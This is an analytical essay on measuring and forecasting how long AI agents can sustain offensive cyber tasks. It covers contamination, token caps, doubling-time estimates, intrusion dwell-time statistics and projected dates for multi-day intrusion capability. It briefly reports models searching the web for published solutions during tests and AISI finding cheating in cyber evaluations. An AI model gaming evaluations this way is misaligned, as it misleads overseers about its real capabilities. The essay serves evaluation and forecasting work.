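Token caps and simple scaffolds make horizons too short, while contamination, where a model has seen a task or its solution in training, makes them too long. Peters and Lyptus both relied on published benchmarks, including tasks from old competitions whose players often post their solutions online. A model that has read the solution to a puzzle can answer from memory, even if the first team to solve it took seven hours. The real software flaws in CVEBench and CyberGym are also publicly known, so models may have read about those.

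An agent with internet access can look up answers it hasn't memorised. In Peters's first study, models searched the web for published solutions several times, until he restricted their network access. Restricting access prevents these searches, but a model may still remember solutions from its training.

In the invented example, a memorised solution would explain why the agent always solves the four-hour task and never the two-hour one. If so, the true 50% horizon is 42 minutes, half the measured one. Contamination could also make growth look too fast, because newer models have usually trained on more recent text and may have seen more of the solutions. AISI's tasks are private, so its estimates are less exposed to this error than those of Peters or Lyptus, but outsiders can't check the tasks for other flaws.

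### The ceiling of the task sets

The most serious problem in estimating a time horizon for current models is that the tasks are too easy for them. Claude Mythos Preview never failed any of AISI's six longest tasks, even under the 2.5-million-token cap. Estimating the 50% horizon requires a range of task lengths over which successes give way to failures, and AISI's suite has no such range for this model.

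Six successes leave a model's time horizon very uncertain. Suppose that all six tasks take eight hours, that the steepness b is 0.6, and that each task counts as one pass or fail because repeated attempts at it mostly give the same result. A model with a 50% horizon of 24 hours would solve all six about 14% of the time. With a horizon of 80 hours, the chance would be 46%, and with 800 hours it would be 90%. Longer horizons always make six successes more likely, so the data give no upper limit. The data are evidence against a horizon much below 24 hours, but that conclusion depends on the assumed steepness.

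Failures on shorter tasks don't solve the problem. If a model fails a few one-hour tasks but none of the eight-hour ones, its measured success rate doesn't fall with task length, and the fitted curve becomes nearly flat. AISI therefore reports very large upper error bars for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and says its tasks are too short to determine how sharply the models' reliability would fall on longer ones.

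AISI's focus on the 80% horizon has a practical advantage, because the 80% horizon reaches the length of its longest task later than the 50% horizon does. With b = 0.6, a model whose 80% horizon has just reached 12 hours has a 50% horizon of about 60 hours, five times the length of AISI's longest task. AISI could still estimate the 80% horizon from its existing tasks, but it would have to extrapolate the 50% horizon entirely from the shape of the curve.

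METR has met the same limit with software, where its tasks go up to 30 hours. It excludes models with a 50% horizon above 16 hours when fitting the trend, and *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), an analysis of the economics of coding agents, follows the same rule. For hacking, Sperisen and colleagues think capture-the-flag tasks may be approaching saturation, the point at which models solve nearly all of them.

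AISI could produce more failures by lowering the token cap again, but the resulting horizon would be even further from what an attacker could achieve. Adding longer tasks that are difficult throughout would work better.

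## How fast the horizon has been doubling

The doubling time comes from the exponential trend that researchers fit to the best models' horizons. On a logarithmic scale, that trend is a straight line:

log₂ H(m) = log₂ H₀ + m / D

- m is the number of months since the start of the trend.
- H(m) is the best models' horizon at that point.
- H₀ is their horizon at the start.
- D is the doubling time in months, so a steeper line means a shorter doubling time.

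The newest figures for hacking are in AISI's *More compute, more capability* (mid-2026). The best models had an 80% horizon of about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours with 50 million. For models from the previous year, the trend line was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. AISI's text gives no doubling time for either line, but a 60% steeper line would shorten AISI's February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months to about 2.9 months.

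The small token budget slows the measured trend because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI compared the cheapest successful run on each task with the task's human solve time, and found that doubling the human time raises the tokens needed by roughly 60 to 100%, with wide variation between tasks. A fixed cap is therefore most likely to cut off attempts at long tasks. Older models mostly failed those tasks anyway, so the cap makes little difference to their results, but it stops newer models from completing some tasks they could otherwise solve.

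The 14-hour estimate is much less certain than the 2-hour one. It is longer than any task in the suite as of May 2026, and the best models rarely fail at such large budgets. The newer analysis uses a penalised fit, which discourages extreme values and can give a finite horizon even when there are very few failures, but the result then depends partly on the strength of the penalty. If the 50% horizon is four to six times the 80% horizon, as METR found for software, an 80% horizon of 14 hours would correspond to a 50% horizon of 56 to 84 hours, far longer than any task in the suite.

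### The estimates in order of date

| Estimate | Success level | Limit per attempt | Models in the trend | Best models' horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, July 2025 | 50% | 15–25 tool calls | Seven, from GPT-2 (2019) to Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 6 minutes | About 5 months |
| AISI, November 2025 | 50% and 80% | – | – | – | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | 80% | 2.5 million tokens | Best models since late 2024 | – | 4.7 months |
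| Lyptus, spring 2026 | 50% | 2 million tokens | Best models since 2019 | 3.2 hours | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus, spring 2026 | 50% | 2 million tokens | Best models since 2024 | 3.2 hours | 5.7 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | 80% | 2.5 million tokens | Best models of the past year | About 2 hours | – |
| AISI, mid-2026 | 80% | 50 million tokens | Best models of the past year | About 14 hours | Line about 60% steeper than at 2.5 million |

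A doubling time of 9.8 months multiplies the horizon by 2.3 over a year, while one of 4.7 months multiplies it by 5.9. Clark reports that the two newest models in Lyptus's data, GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6, lie above both of Lyptus's trend lines. Even the faster line therefore understates the best models' horizons in February 2026.

A cruder measure also shows rapid progress. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) grades tasks by the experience they require. In 2023, models completed apprentice-level tasks, which need less than a year of experience. In 2025, they began completing expert-level tasks, which typically need more than ten years.

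### Why the doubling times differ

Lyptus's two figures come from the same study and differ only in their start date. Growth has been faster since 2024 than on average since 2019, so starting the trend line with GPT-2 in 2019 gives a longer doubling time. AISI's estimate of 4.7 months is measured from even later, in late 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) appeared.

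Peters's line also begins with GPT-2, so the start date can't explain why Peters got a doubling time of 5 months. At that rate, the horizon would have doubled about 13 times between GPT-2 and June 2025. For it to reach six minutes by then, GPT-2's horizon would have been about three hundredths of a second, far shorter than any task in the study. According to The Decoder, Lyptus put GPT-2's horizon at 30 seconds, about 900 times as long.

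This difference comes from the very short tasks. Peters assigned GPT-2 a score of zero on every competition puzzle, so its horizon depended on terminal commands that Peters thought an expert could type in seconds. Lyptus gave longer times to the tasks in those sets. A longer starting horizon means less growth over the same period, and so a longer doubling time. Peters's 5 months is close to AISI's 4.7 largely by coincidence, as the two figures cover different periods.

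The choice of success rate probably matters less. AISI's November estimate of the doubling time was 8 months at both 50% and 80% success, as expected if all models' success rates fall equally steeply with task length. But the choice does matter for some kinds of work. Clark describes a study by MIT researchers of text-based tasks from ordinary jobs, covering mid-2024 to the third quarter of 2025. The task length at which the best models succeeded half the time rose from 3–4 hours to a week. At a 70% success rate, it rose from a minute to an hour. If a week means 40 working hours, task length doubled about three and a half times at 50% success and nearly six times at 70%.

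All of these trends also rest on few models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* covers AISI's capture-the-flag results for ten models from April 2025 to April 2026, and a trend uses only those that were the best of their time. AISI refitted the line behind its February estimate with each model left out in turn, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

This check shows that no single model produced the 4.7-month estimate, but it can't detect an error that affects all the models, such as a wrong human time for a long task. It is also a poor guide to how much new models can change the estimate. AISI's estimate fell from 8 months to 4.7 between November and February, a far larger change than leaving out any one model caused. AISI's May post gives no start date for the 8-month figure, so part of the fall might come from starting the newer estimate at a later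 date.

The trend is also somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks, as METR acknowledges in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revision of its software measurements. Part of the reason may be that models improve unevenly. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite. AISI's suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, so a few such reversals could noticeably change the newest models' horizons.

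Cheating could distort the slope in the other direction. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating behaviour in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If evaluators count flags a model obtained through shortcuts as successes, they overestimate its horizon. If more capable models find more shortcuts, this would also make growth look too fast.

### From six minutes to three hours

Peters measured a 50% horizon of six minutes in June 2025, and Lyptus measured 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex, a model from February 2026. The difference may not represent eight months of progress, even though the Lyptus study grew out of Peters's. Peters says in *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering* that the grants for that career change led to the formation of Lyptus.

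With a doubling time of 5 months, six minutes should have grown to

6 × 2^(8/5) ≈ 18 minutes

by February 2026. Lyptus measured 186 minutes, about ten times as much. If all of the growth from 6 minutes to 186 were progress, the horizon would have doubled five times in eight months, or once every seven weeks. Lyptus's own data rule this out as a steady rate, since its doubling time since 2024 is 5.7 months.

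Extending Lyptus's trend backwards, with its doubling time of 5.7 months, gives a horizon of about 70 minutes eight months before it reached 186 minutes. This is close to Petrov and Volkov's estimate of about an hour for the agents in their spring 2025 contest. Both estimates suggest that Peters's figure of six minutes was too low for the models of the time, at least by the standard of an ordinary professional.

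Several parts of the measurement changed between the two studies:

- Lyptus's human times start higher than Peters's in every task set the two studies share. Longer human times lengthen the horizon with no change in the models.
- Peters stopped an agent after 15 to 25 tool calls, meaning uses of a tool such as the command line. Lyptus allowed 2 million tokens, which leaves more room to recover from a wrong turn.
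- About two thirds of Peters's 552 tasks were short terminal commands, and Peters noted that tasks longer than about ten minutes were scarce. Lyptus used fewer tasks overall and added two sets of longer ones.

Some of the tenfold gap is probably real progress. In late 2025 Peters noted that the success rate of OpenAI's models on the company's internal capture-the-flag benchmark had risen from 27% with GPT-5 in August to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. On a success curve with a steepness of 0.6, three months of growth at Peters's rate would have raised the success rate from 27% to only about 35%.

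The published totals don't show how much each change contributed. Both studies tested o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Lyptus has released its data, so researchers could find out by comparing these models' horizons across the two studies. The models did not change between the studies, so any difference must come from the tasks, the human times, the limits on each attempt, or chance. Until someone makes that comparison, the doubling time within either study is better evidence about progress than the rise from one study to the other.

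### The break from trend in April 2026

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, did much better than either of AISI's trends predicted. In May, AISI said it could not tell whether the two models were an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July, counts them among the largest jumps in cyber capability AISI has seen since it began testing in 2023.

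An invented example shows why this is hard to settle. Three models come out six months apart, with horizons of 10, 20 and 40 minutes, so the doubling time is six months. A fourth comes out three months later with a horizon of 160 minutes, nearly three times what the trend predicts. A line fitted to all four models gives a doubling time of about 4.1 months, whether the fourth model was a one-off or the start of a faster trend.

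Results from later models would show whether the horizon jumped once or is now doubling faster. After a one-off jump, later models would follow a line parallel to the old trend and stay the same number of months ahead of it. If the doubling time has fallen from 4.7 months to 3, the horizon would grow 16-fold over the next year instead of about sixfold, and models would keep moving further ahead of the old trend. AISI's existing tasks are poorly suited to telling the two apart because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 already solve nearly all of the longest ones.

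Comparing single models' horizons at 2.5 million tokens doesn't help much either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes in September 2025, and the best models had about 2 hours by mid-2026, which implies a doubling every two to three months. But AISI describes Sonnet 4.5 as below the cyber frontier, so part of the rise reflects the gap between it and the best models of its time, and the frontier's horizon doubled more slowly than this.

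*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the AI research group Epoch AI, offers a check that doesn't depend on human solve times. It combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index, on which scores had risen in a roughly straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that line (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

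If a lead in months on the index corresponds to the same lead on AISI's 4.7-month trend, Mythos Preview's horizon would be about 2.8 times the length the trend predicts, with a range of 1.6 to 6.8. The index overlaps with AISI's evidence because it includes AISI's capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges. But much of Mythos Preview's lead came from other tests, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym, in which models develop attacks on known flaws in widely used software such as the Linux kernel. The jump above the trend is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of AISI's six long tasks.

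Epoch AI found clear evidence of a jump in developing exploits, but less of a jump in discovering vulnerabilities. Organisations with access to Mythos Preview found many more vulnerabilities than before, but they also spent far more looking for them. The model found only one low-severity flaw in curl, a heavily audited code library that several AI tools had already scanned. A large advance in one skill could raise scores considerably on tasks where the lack of that skill was the obstacle, but help much less with other parts of an intrusion.

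The size of the jump also depends on the version of Mythos Preview tested. Anthropic provided an early checkpoint (a version saved partway through development) and a stronger one in April. Epoch AI found the early version very close to GPT-5.5, so people who compared the two models reached different conclusions depending on which version they used. A plot with one point per model name doesn't show the improvement between versions.

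Anthropic's next model in the family, Claude Mythos 5, came out in June and improved only modestly on cyber benchmarks. Two months is too short a gap for this to show that the earlier jump was a one-off. In that time, the horizon would grow by about a third with a doubling time of 4.7 months, and by about 60% with one of 3 months. By late October, AISI's blog listed no later post on doubling times.

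### Comparison with software

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's capability measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that requires judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

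It is easy to check whether a model has found a hidden flag, so the cyber horizons probably measure the kind of work on which models improve fastest. An attacker also has to make decisions with no immediate right answer, such as which of several machines is worth attacking. The measured doubling times may not apply to those decisions.

To compare growth rates directly, AISI fitted a trend to METR's software results, starting with o1-preview, a reasoning model from late 2024. The 80% horizon had doubled every 4.2 months, or every 4.0 months with Mythos Preview included. AISI's cyber doubling time for roughly the same period, before Mythos Preview, was 4.7 months. The difference is small, especially as the two suites were used to test slightly different sets of models.

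Software growth has also sped up. In METR's original trend for 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months, which is slower than the recent rate. Peters thought the cyber and software rates were similar because the same forces drive both, including larger models, better training methods and more computation while a model works on a problem. If so, the software trend is useful evidence that the cyber trend does not just reflect one set of puzzles. The two trends are not fully independent, though, because a single strong model raises both.

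Although the two horizons grew at similar rates, Peters's six minutes for hacking was a tenth of METR's figure of about an hour for software at the time. Peters suggested that, besides the elite competition times, the gap could come from two things that make hacking harder for models. An attacker often has to explore with little useful feedback, and one wrong step can break a whole chain of exploits, whereas a programmer usually gets an error message and can fix the mistake. The later Lyptus results suggest that the competition times mattered more, but they don't rule out the other explanations.

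A recent reanalysis of METR's data suggests that the growth rate is also more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human solve times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic timing error as large as the typical difference between people changed them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

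ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger people had attempted the harder tasks, a pattern that could change the doubling time. This problem may affect the cyber studies more because they have fewer timed attempts at long tasks. METR has the same weakness to some degree, since its January 2026 suite has measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

### Models that anyone can download

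All the doubling times above are for the best models, which are closed, so users can reach them only through their developers. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, trail them by some months. Lyptus found that GLM-5, a Chinese open-weight model from early 2026, was 5.7 months behind the best closed models. In July, AISI found that the newer GLM-5.2 did about as well on AISI's self-contained tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier, while DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed by five months. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

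If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, a lag of four or five months means the best open-weight models have about half the horizon of the best closed ones. The gap in mid-2026 was probably larger, because AISI matched these open-weight models to closed models that came out before the April jump. AISI says its results don't show whether open-weight models will make a similar jump.

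## How long an intrusion lasts, by three different clocks

A forecaster who has a horizon and a doubling time still needs a target, the length the horizon must reach before an agent could probably carry out a multi-day intrusion. But "multi-day" can refer to any of three clocks:

- Expert working time is the hours of skilled human labour that the operation would take.
- Agent run time is the clock time an AI agent spends on it.
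- Dwell time is the number of days the attacker is inside the network before being detected.

Of the three clocks, only expert working time uses the same units as a time horizon, which METR (2026) describes as an amount of serial human labour. Work that people could do in parallel doesn't add to a time horizon, so the target should be the expert working time needed for the longest chain of steps that must be done in order.

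Public statistics on real intrusions mostly measure how much time passed between two events, not how many hours anyone worked.

### What the incident data measure

The best-known figures come from security companies that investigate break-ins for their customers. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) covers 661 cases up to October 2025, 84% of them at organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) covers more than 750 major incidents. The table's breakdown of Mandiant's dwell times comes from Zhang's *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026).

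| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Typical value | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dwell time (Mandiant) | Attacker enters the network | Detection | Median 14 days | About 42% within a week, 20% from 8 to 30 days, 27% from 31 days to six months, 12% longer |
| Dwell time (Sophos) | Attacker enters the network | Detection | Median 3 days | Medians of 2 to 6 days, depending on the type of case |
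| Time to data theft (Sophos) | Start of the attack | Attacker copies data out | 79 hours | – |
| Time to data theft (Palo Alto Networks) | First access | Attacker copies data out | – | 72 minutes in the fastest cases |

The two median dwell times differ by a factor of almost five, probably in large part because the companies have different customers. More than two thirds of Sophos's cases came from its monitoring service, where the median was two days, compared with five days for organisations that called in its incident response team. Mandiant investigates targeted attacks, including many by spies. Its median for espionage was 122 days, and intrusions involving one stealthy backdoor, BRICKSTORM, lasted 393 days on average. Neither company's median describes intrusions in general, and both exclude undetected ones.

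Dwell time depends on the defender as much as on the attacker, so an attacker who does the same work in two networks can have very different dwell times. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, the median was about nine days when the victim found the intrusion itself and 25 days when an outsider reported it.

The start date of an intrusion can also be uncertain. Mandiant notes that organisations often keep logs for only 90 days, so after an intrusion of 393 days they may be unable to tell how the attacker got in. Sophos found firewalls that kept logs for seven days by default, and some for only 24 hours. If investigators date the intrusion from the earliest trace they can find, the recorded dwell time may be too short.

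Time to data theft is a better measure of how fast attackers work, because it stops when they achieve something. But Palo Alto Networks's headline, "Attacks Now 4x Faster", compares only the fastest cases of each year, and the summary gives no median. Sophos's figure did not fall from the median of 73 hours that Sophos (2025) reported the year before, although the earlier figure covered three types of case and the newer one covers all attack types.

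Some evidence suggests that attacks have sped up over a longer period. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' incident response team, in which the mean time to data theft fell from nine days in 2021 to about two in 2024. A few very long cases can raise a mean considerably, so the typical attack may have changed less. All these companies sell detection or response services, which customers have more reason to buy if attackers are getting faster. I would trust their figures to within a few days for the kinds of customer they serve, but not as a measure of all attackers.

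### Why dwell time is a poor measure of labour

An attacker can spend most of their time in a network waiting. In one phishing case that Sophos describes, an attacker stole employees' logins with a first wave of emails and sent a second wave from a hijacked account. A third wave, almost identical to the earlier ones, followed nearly a week later. The attacker still had access because the company had been slow to reset logins. Dwell time includes the days between the second and third waves, but preparing the third may have taken an hour or two.

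*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) contrasts criminals, who aim for immediate impact, with espionage groups, who aim to stay in the network. An espionage group might do most of its difficult work in the first week and then collect documents for months. Mandiant's figures also include North Koreans who get hired as remote IT workers under false identities, whose median dwell time was 122 days. They presumably spend much of that time doing the job they were hired for.

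Attackers may also wait for the victim's staff to go home. Sophos found that 88% of ransomware deployments and 79% of data thefts happened outside business hours. About 70% of the week falls outside 8am to 6pm on weekdays, so attacks at random times would produce a figure close to the one for data theft. The ransomware figure is better evidence of deliberate timing, though some attackers may live in another time zone.

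Intrusions used to involve more waiting when one criminal group broke in and handed over access to another, which stole the data or deployed the ransomware. Mandiant found that the median time between the first group's access and the second's fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. But the second group can wait as long as it likes before using its access, so the 22-second median is a poor guide to when people start work. In one case that Help Net Security describes, about 70 minutes passed before the second group did anything by hand. Handovers occurred in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations.

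Dwell time can also understate labour, since it leaves out everything before entry. Zhang notes that investigations typically begin at the point of first access, because reconnaissance and setting up infrastructure may leave few traces. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report* (2026) describes access brokers, criminals who do the labour-intensive work of breaking in and then sell the access to others, such as ransomware groups. The target should include that work if the forecast is about an agent that breaks in, but not if the agent starts with purchased access.

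Several people can also work at once. Three operators who each work ten hours a day for two days put in 60 hours of labour within 48 hours of dwell time. Dwell time also ends at detection, but attackers can keep working until someone removes them.

The two clocks are probably closest for ransomware, where the attackers often end the dwell time themselves by announcing the attack. The attackers informed the victim in 44% of Mandiant's ransomware cases. Even then, dwell time includes nights, waiting and any time the group spent working on other victims.

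### How far expert time and agent time can differ

AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved a reverse-engineering task in about 10 minutes that took an expert about 12 hours. The agent was about 72 times as fast, but a time horizon counts the result only as a success on a 12-hour task.

Multiplying an agent's run time by 72 does not reliably give expert hours, because agents' speed advantage over humans varies by task. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026) compares an agent system called CAI with humans on capture-the-flag tasks. CAI was 799 times as fast on tasks labelled "very easy", but its speed advantage nearly disappeared on harder ones. The tasks cost $109 in model fees, compared with an estimated $17,218 for human labour.

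Some comparisons also confuse human labour with calendar time. *AIRTBench* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on AI systems, reports human solving times that probably include time spent on other things. The average for one challenge is 2,440 hours, more than a year of full-time work, and people can't plausibly have worked on one puzzle for that long. The average for one of the simpler challenges is 41.6 hours, which may also be mostly idle time. Models that solved that challenge took between 0.4 and 1.4 minutes, so the apparent speedup of at least 1,700 times may be too high.

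Speed comparisons also leave out the tasks that agents fail. No model solved the 2,440-hour challenge, so there is no agent time to compare with the human time. An agent can do some tasks hundreds of times as fast as a person and still be unable to complete an operation because it fails at one required step.

On a live network, an agent's speed also depends on things it doesn't control, such as how long a scan takes or how fast it can copy data out. The survey by Lazer and colleagues mentions a simulated ransomware attack that agents ran in about 25 minutes. This is evidence that agents can complete a whole attack quickly when they don't have to wait, but a simulation can easily leave out the delays they would face on a live network.

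### One operation on all three clocks

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an attacker spends three weeks in a company's network and puts in 40 hours of labour, all of it serial. Suppose also that an agent does the same work ten times as fast.

| What happens | Days in the network | Expert working time | Agent run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securing a foothold and mapping the network | 2 | 10 hours | 1 hour |
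| Waiting for an administrator to log in | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Stealing the administrator's password and reaching the database | 5 | 24 hours | 2.4 hours |
| Working on a different victim | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Finding the valuable data and copying it out | 1 | 6 hours | 0.6 hours |
| Remaining in the network until detected | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 21 | 40 hours | 4 hours |

The human operation had a dwell time of 21 days (504 hours), and the data theft came at the end of day 19. The attacker was working for about 8% of the 504 hours.

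The agent needs only four hours of run time, but it can't make the administrator log in sooner. It could skip the six days spent on another victim, because a second copy of the agent can handle that victim. It would then steal the data after a little over five days. If detection still came two days later, the dwell time would be about a week. The agent would therefore cut the time on the labour clock by a factor of ten, but the dwell time by only a factor of three.

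The tenfold speed-up is generous. If the expert spent four of the 40 hours waiting for scans and downloads that an agent can't speed up, the agent would need those four hours plus 3.6 hours for everything else, making it only about five times as fast overall.

A forecaster who treated all 504 hours of dwell time as labour would set the target 3.7 doublings too high, making the forecast date about 17 months too late at AISI's February doubling time of 4.7 months. Using the four hours of agent run time instead would set the target 3.3 doublings too low and make the date nearly 16 months too early.

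### Why the target is 40 hours

The projection uses a target of 40 hours of serial expert working time, which is one expert's working week. This target is a convention, because Mandiant, Sophos and Palo Alto Networks publish elapsed times, and those can't be converted to hours of labour without knowing how many people were working and when.

The incident data allow a rough check of the 40-hour figure. In Sophos's cases, attackers took about 79 hours to steal data. Someone working 12 hours a day could do only about 39 hours of work in that time, and most attackers probably did much less. So 40 hours is likely high for the part of an ordinary criminal intrusion that happens inside a small company's network. For an espionage operation with a dwell time of 122 days, 40 hours would be only 20 minutes of work a day, which seems low for a group that had to get in, explore the network and remain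 hidden.

Another advantage of a working week is that it is not too far beyond the task lengths researchers have measured. It is 3.3 times as long as AISI's longest cyber task and a third longer than the longest software tasks METR used. Peters also forecast a week-long horizon, which is comparable if that week means working hours.

A forecaster could reasonably choose other targets, depending on which attackers they are worried about. Zhang sorts attackers by how long they pursue a goal, from less than a day to more than six months. These categories can't be used directly as targets, because Zhang's "time horizon" means calendar time and includes preparation. They do show why a single number can't represent both an opportunistic thief and a patient state agency.

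| Target in expert working time | What it could represent | Distance from the 40-hour target |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | One working day, perhaps enough for a quick theft | 2.3 doublings less |
| 16 hours | Two working days, the least that could be called multi-day | 1.3 doublings less |
| 40 hours | One working week | – |
| 80 hours | Two working weeks, for a larger or better-protected network | 1 doubling more |
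| 167 hours | One working month, the target that Kwa and colleagues used for software | 2.1 doublings more |

A lower target is easier to justify if the concern is ordinary crime, since criminals can pay to skip the first stage. For espionage, the case for a higher target is stronger, because attackers may have to develop new tools for a particular victim and keep them working for months. Hours of labour also don't measure the difficulty of avoiding detection, which can make a short operation harder than a long one.

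## Projecting the date of a multi-day horizon

Given a current horizon, a doubling time and a target, the forecast date takes one line of arithmetic. If the best models' horizon is H today and doubles every D months, it reaches the target T after

months to target = D × log₂(T / H).

The logarithm is the number of doublings remaining. The target here is 40 hours, one expert's working week. A horizon of 3.1 hours has to grow about 13-fold to reach it, which is 3.7 doublings. At 5.7 months per doubling, that takes 21 months. Counting from February 2026, when GPT-5.3 Codex came out, the projected date is November 2027.

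The table shows the same calculation for other published figures. The first three rows use Lyptus's horizons and doubling times, as The Decoder reports them, and the last two use AISI's.

| Starting horizon | Success level | Start | Doubling time | Doublings needed | 40-hour date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 hours (2 million tokens) | 50% | February 2026 | 5.7 months | 3.7 | November 2027 |
| 3.1 hours (2 million tokens) | 50% | February 2026 | 9.8 months | 3.7 | February 2029 |
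| 10.5 hours (10 million tokens) | 50% | February 2026 | 5.7 months | 1.9 | January 2027 |
| 16 minutes (2.5 million tokens) | 80% | September 2025 | 4.7 months | 7.2 | July 2028 |
| 16 minutes (2.5 million tokens) | 80% | September 2025 | 8 months | 7.2 | July 2030 |

The dates span three and a half years. The 80% dates are later partly because the standard is stricter and partly because they start from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was already behind the best models when it came out.

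A range around any one of these dates could easily be too narrow. AISI's leave-one-out range of doubling times, 4.1 to 5.0 months, would move the July 2028 date only to between March and September of that year. The models released in April 2026 were a much bigger surprise than that range suggests.

### The dates that 2026 has overtaken

The projection of July 2030 is already out of date. It assumes a doubling time of 8 months, which would take the 80% horizon from 16 minutes to two hours by August 2027, but AISI's best models had reached about two hours by mid-2026 under the same token cap. The projection of February 2029 is hardly better, because it uses the average growth rate since 2019, and Lyptus's newest models were already ahead of that trend.

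The projected dates of November 2027 and July 2028 look a few months too late. A two-hour horizon in mid-2026 is about four months ahead of AISI's trend of doubling every 4.7 months, which moves the July 2028 date to March 2028. The November 2027 date is based on a 50% horizon, so revising it requires converting the two hours to that measure. If the ratio between the two horizons is the same as for METR's software tasks, the 50% horizon was 8 to 12 hours in mid-2026. At Lyptus's recent growth rate, it would reach 40 hours between May and August 2027.

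These projections assume a budget of 2 to 2.5 million tokens. With 50 million tokens, the same conversion puts AISI's 50% horizon in mid-2026 at 56 to 84 hours. If that is right, the best models had passed 40 hours before the earliest date in the table, but the estimate extrapolates far beyond AISI's longest task.

A long horizon on self-contained tasks also doesn't guarantee that a model can link steps together. GPT-5.3 Codex, the model with the 10.5-hour horizon, completed none of the scenarios in CyScenarioBench, which require a whole attack, including planning and recovering from failures, according to Irregular's *Model Evaluation*. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average success rates of 27% for the later GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra. A forecast based only on the 10.5-hour horizon would therefore have overstated how close the February model was to multi-step ability,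 which did arrive later in 2026.

The dates in the table depend most on the doubling time. Lyptus's two rates give dates 15 months apart, and AISI's give dates two years apart, but in both cases a forecaster had good reason to prefer the more recent rate. Among forecasts that used the more recent rate, the token budget mattered most. Raising it from 2 to 10 million tokens brought the Lyptus date forward by ten months. In AISI's mid-2026 results, raising it from 2.5 to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon by 2.8 doublings, or 13 months of progress at 4.7 months per doubling. The choice between 50% and 80% success shifts the date slightly less, by 9 to 12 months.

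The doubling time also matters less as the target gets closer. An error of one month in the doubling time moves the projected date by seven months when seven doublings remain, but by about six weeks when one and a half remain. An error of a factor of two in the current horizon always moves the date by one full doubling time. For a 40-hour target, a better measurement of what today's models can do on long tasks would now help more than a better estimate of the trend.

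### Peters's week

In July 2025 Peters wrote that a six-minute horizon could become a full week "in a little over five years", but Peters's own doubling time of five months gives an earlier date. A 40-hour work week is 400 times as long as six minutes, so the horizon would reach it after 8.6 doublings, or 3.6 years, in early 2029. It would reach a 168-hour calendar week after 10.7 doublings, or 4.5 years, in late 2029.

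Peters doesn't show the calculation, so the reason for the difference is uncertain. Peters may have mistakenly used METR's seven-month doubling time for software, which the same paragraph mentions. At that rate, the horizon would reach a 40-hour week in almost exactly five years.

The starting horizon was probably about as large a source of error. Petrov and Volkov estimated a horizon of around an hour for the agents of spring 2025, ten times Peters's figure. A horizon of one hour in June 2025 that doubles every five months reaches 40 hours around September 2027. That is close to the November 2027 date from Lyptus's data and more than a year earlier than the date projected from Peters's six minutes.

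### Success rates on tasks longer than any tested

An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would fail half of its 40-hour tasks. Estimating how often an agent with a shorter horizon would complete such tasks, or how long the horizon must be for 80% success on them, requires knowing how the success rate changes with task length at lengths where there is no data.

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed a very simple shape in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* Suppose that an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, where the minutes are those a human would need. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

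P = 2^(−t / H),

where H is its 50% horizon. H works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success.

For an agent with a 10.5-hour horizon, a 40-hour task is 3.8 half-lives long, and 2^(−3.8) is about 7%. To succeed 80% of the time, the agent needs a horizon of

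H = 40 / log₂(1.25) ≈ 124 hours.

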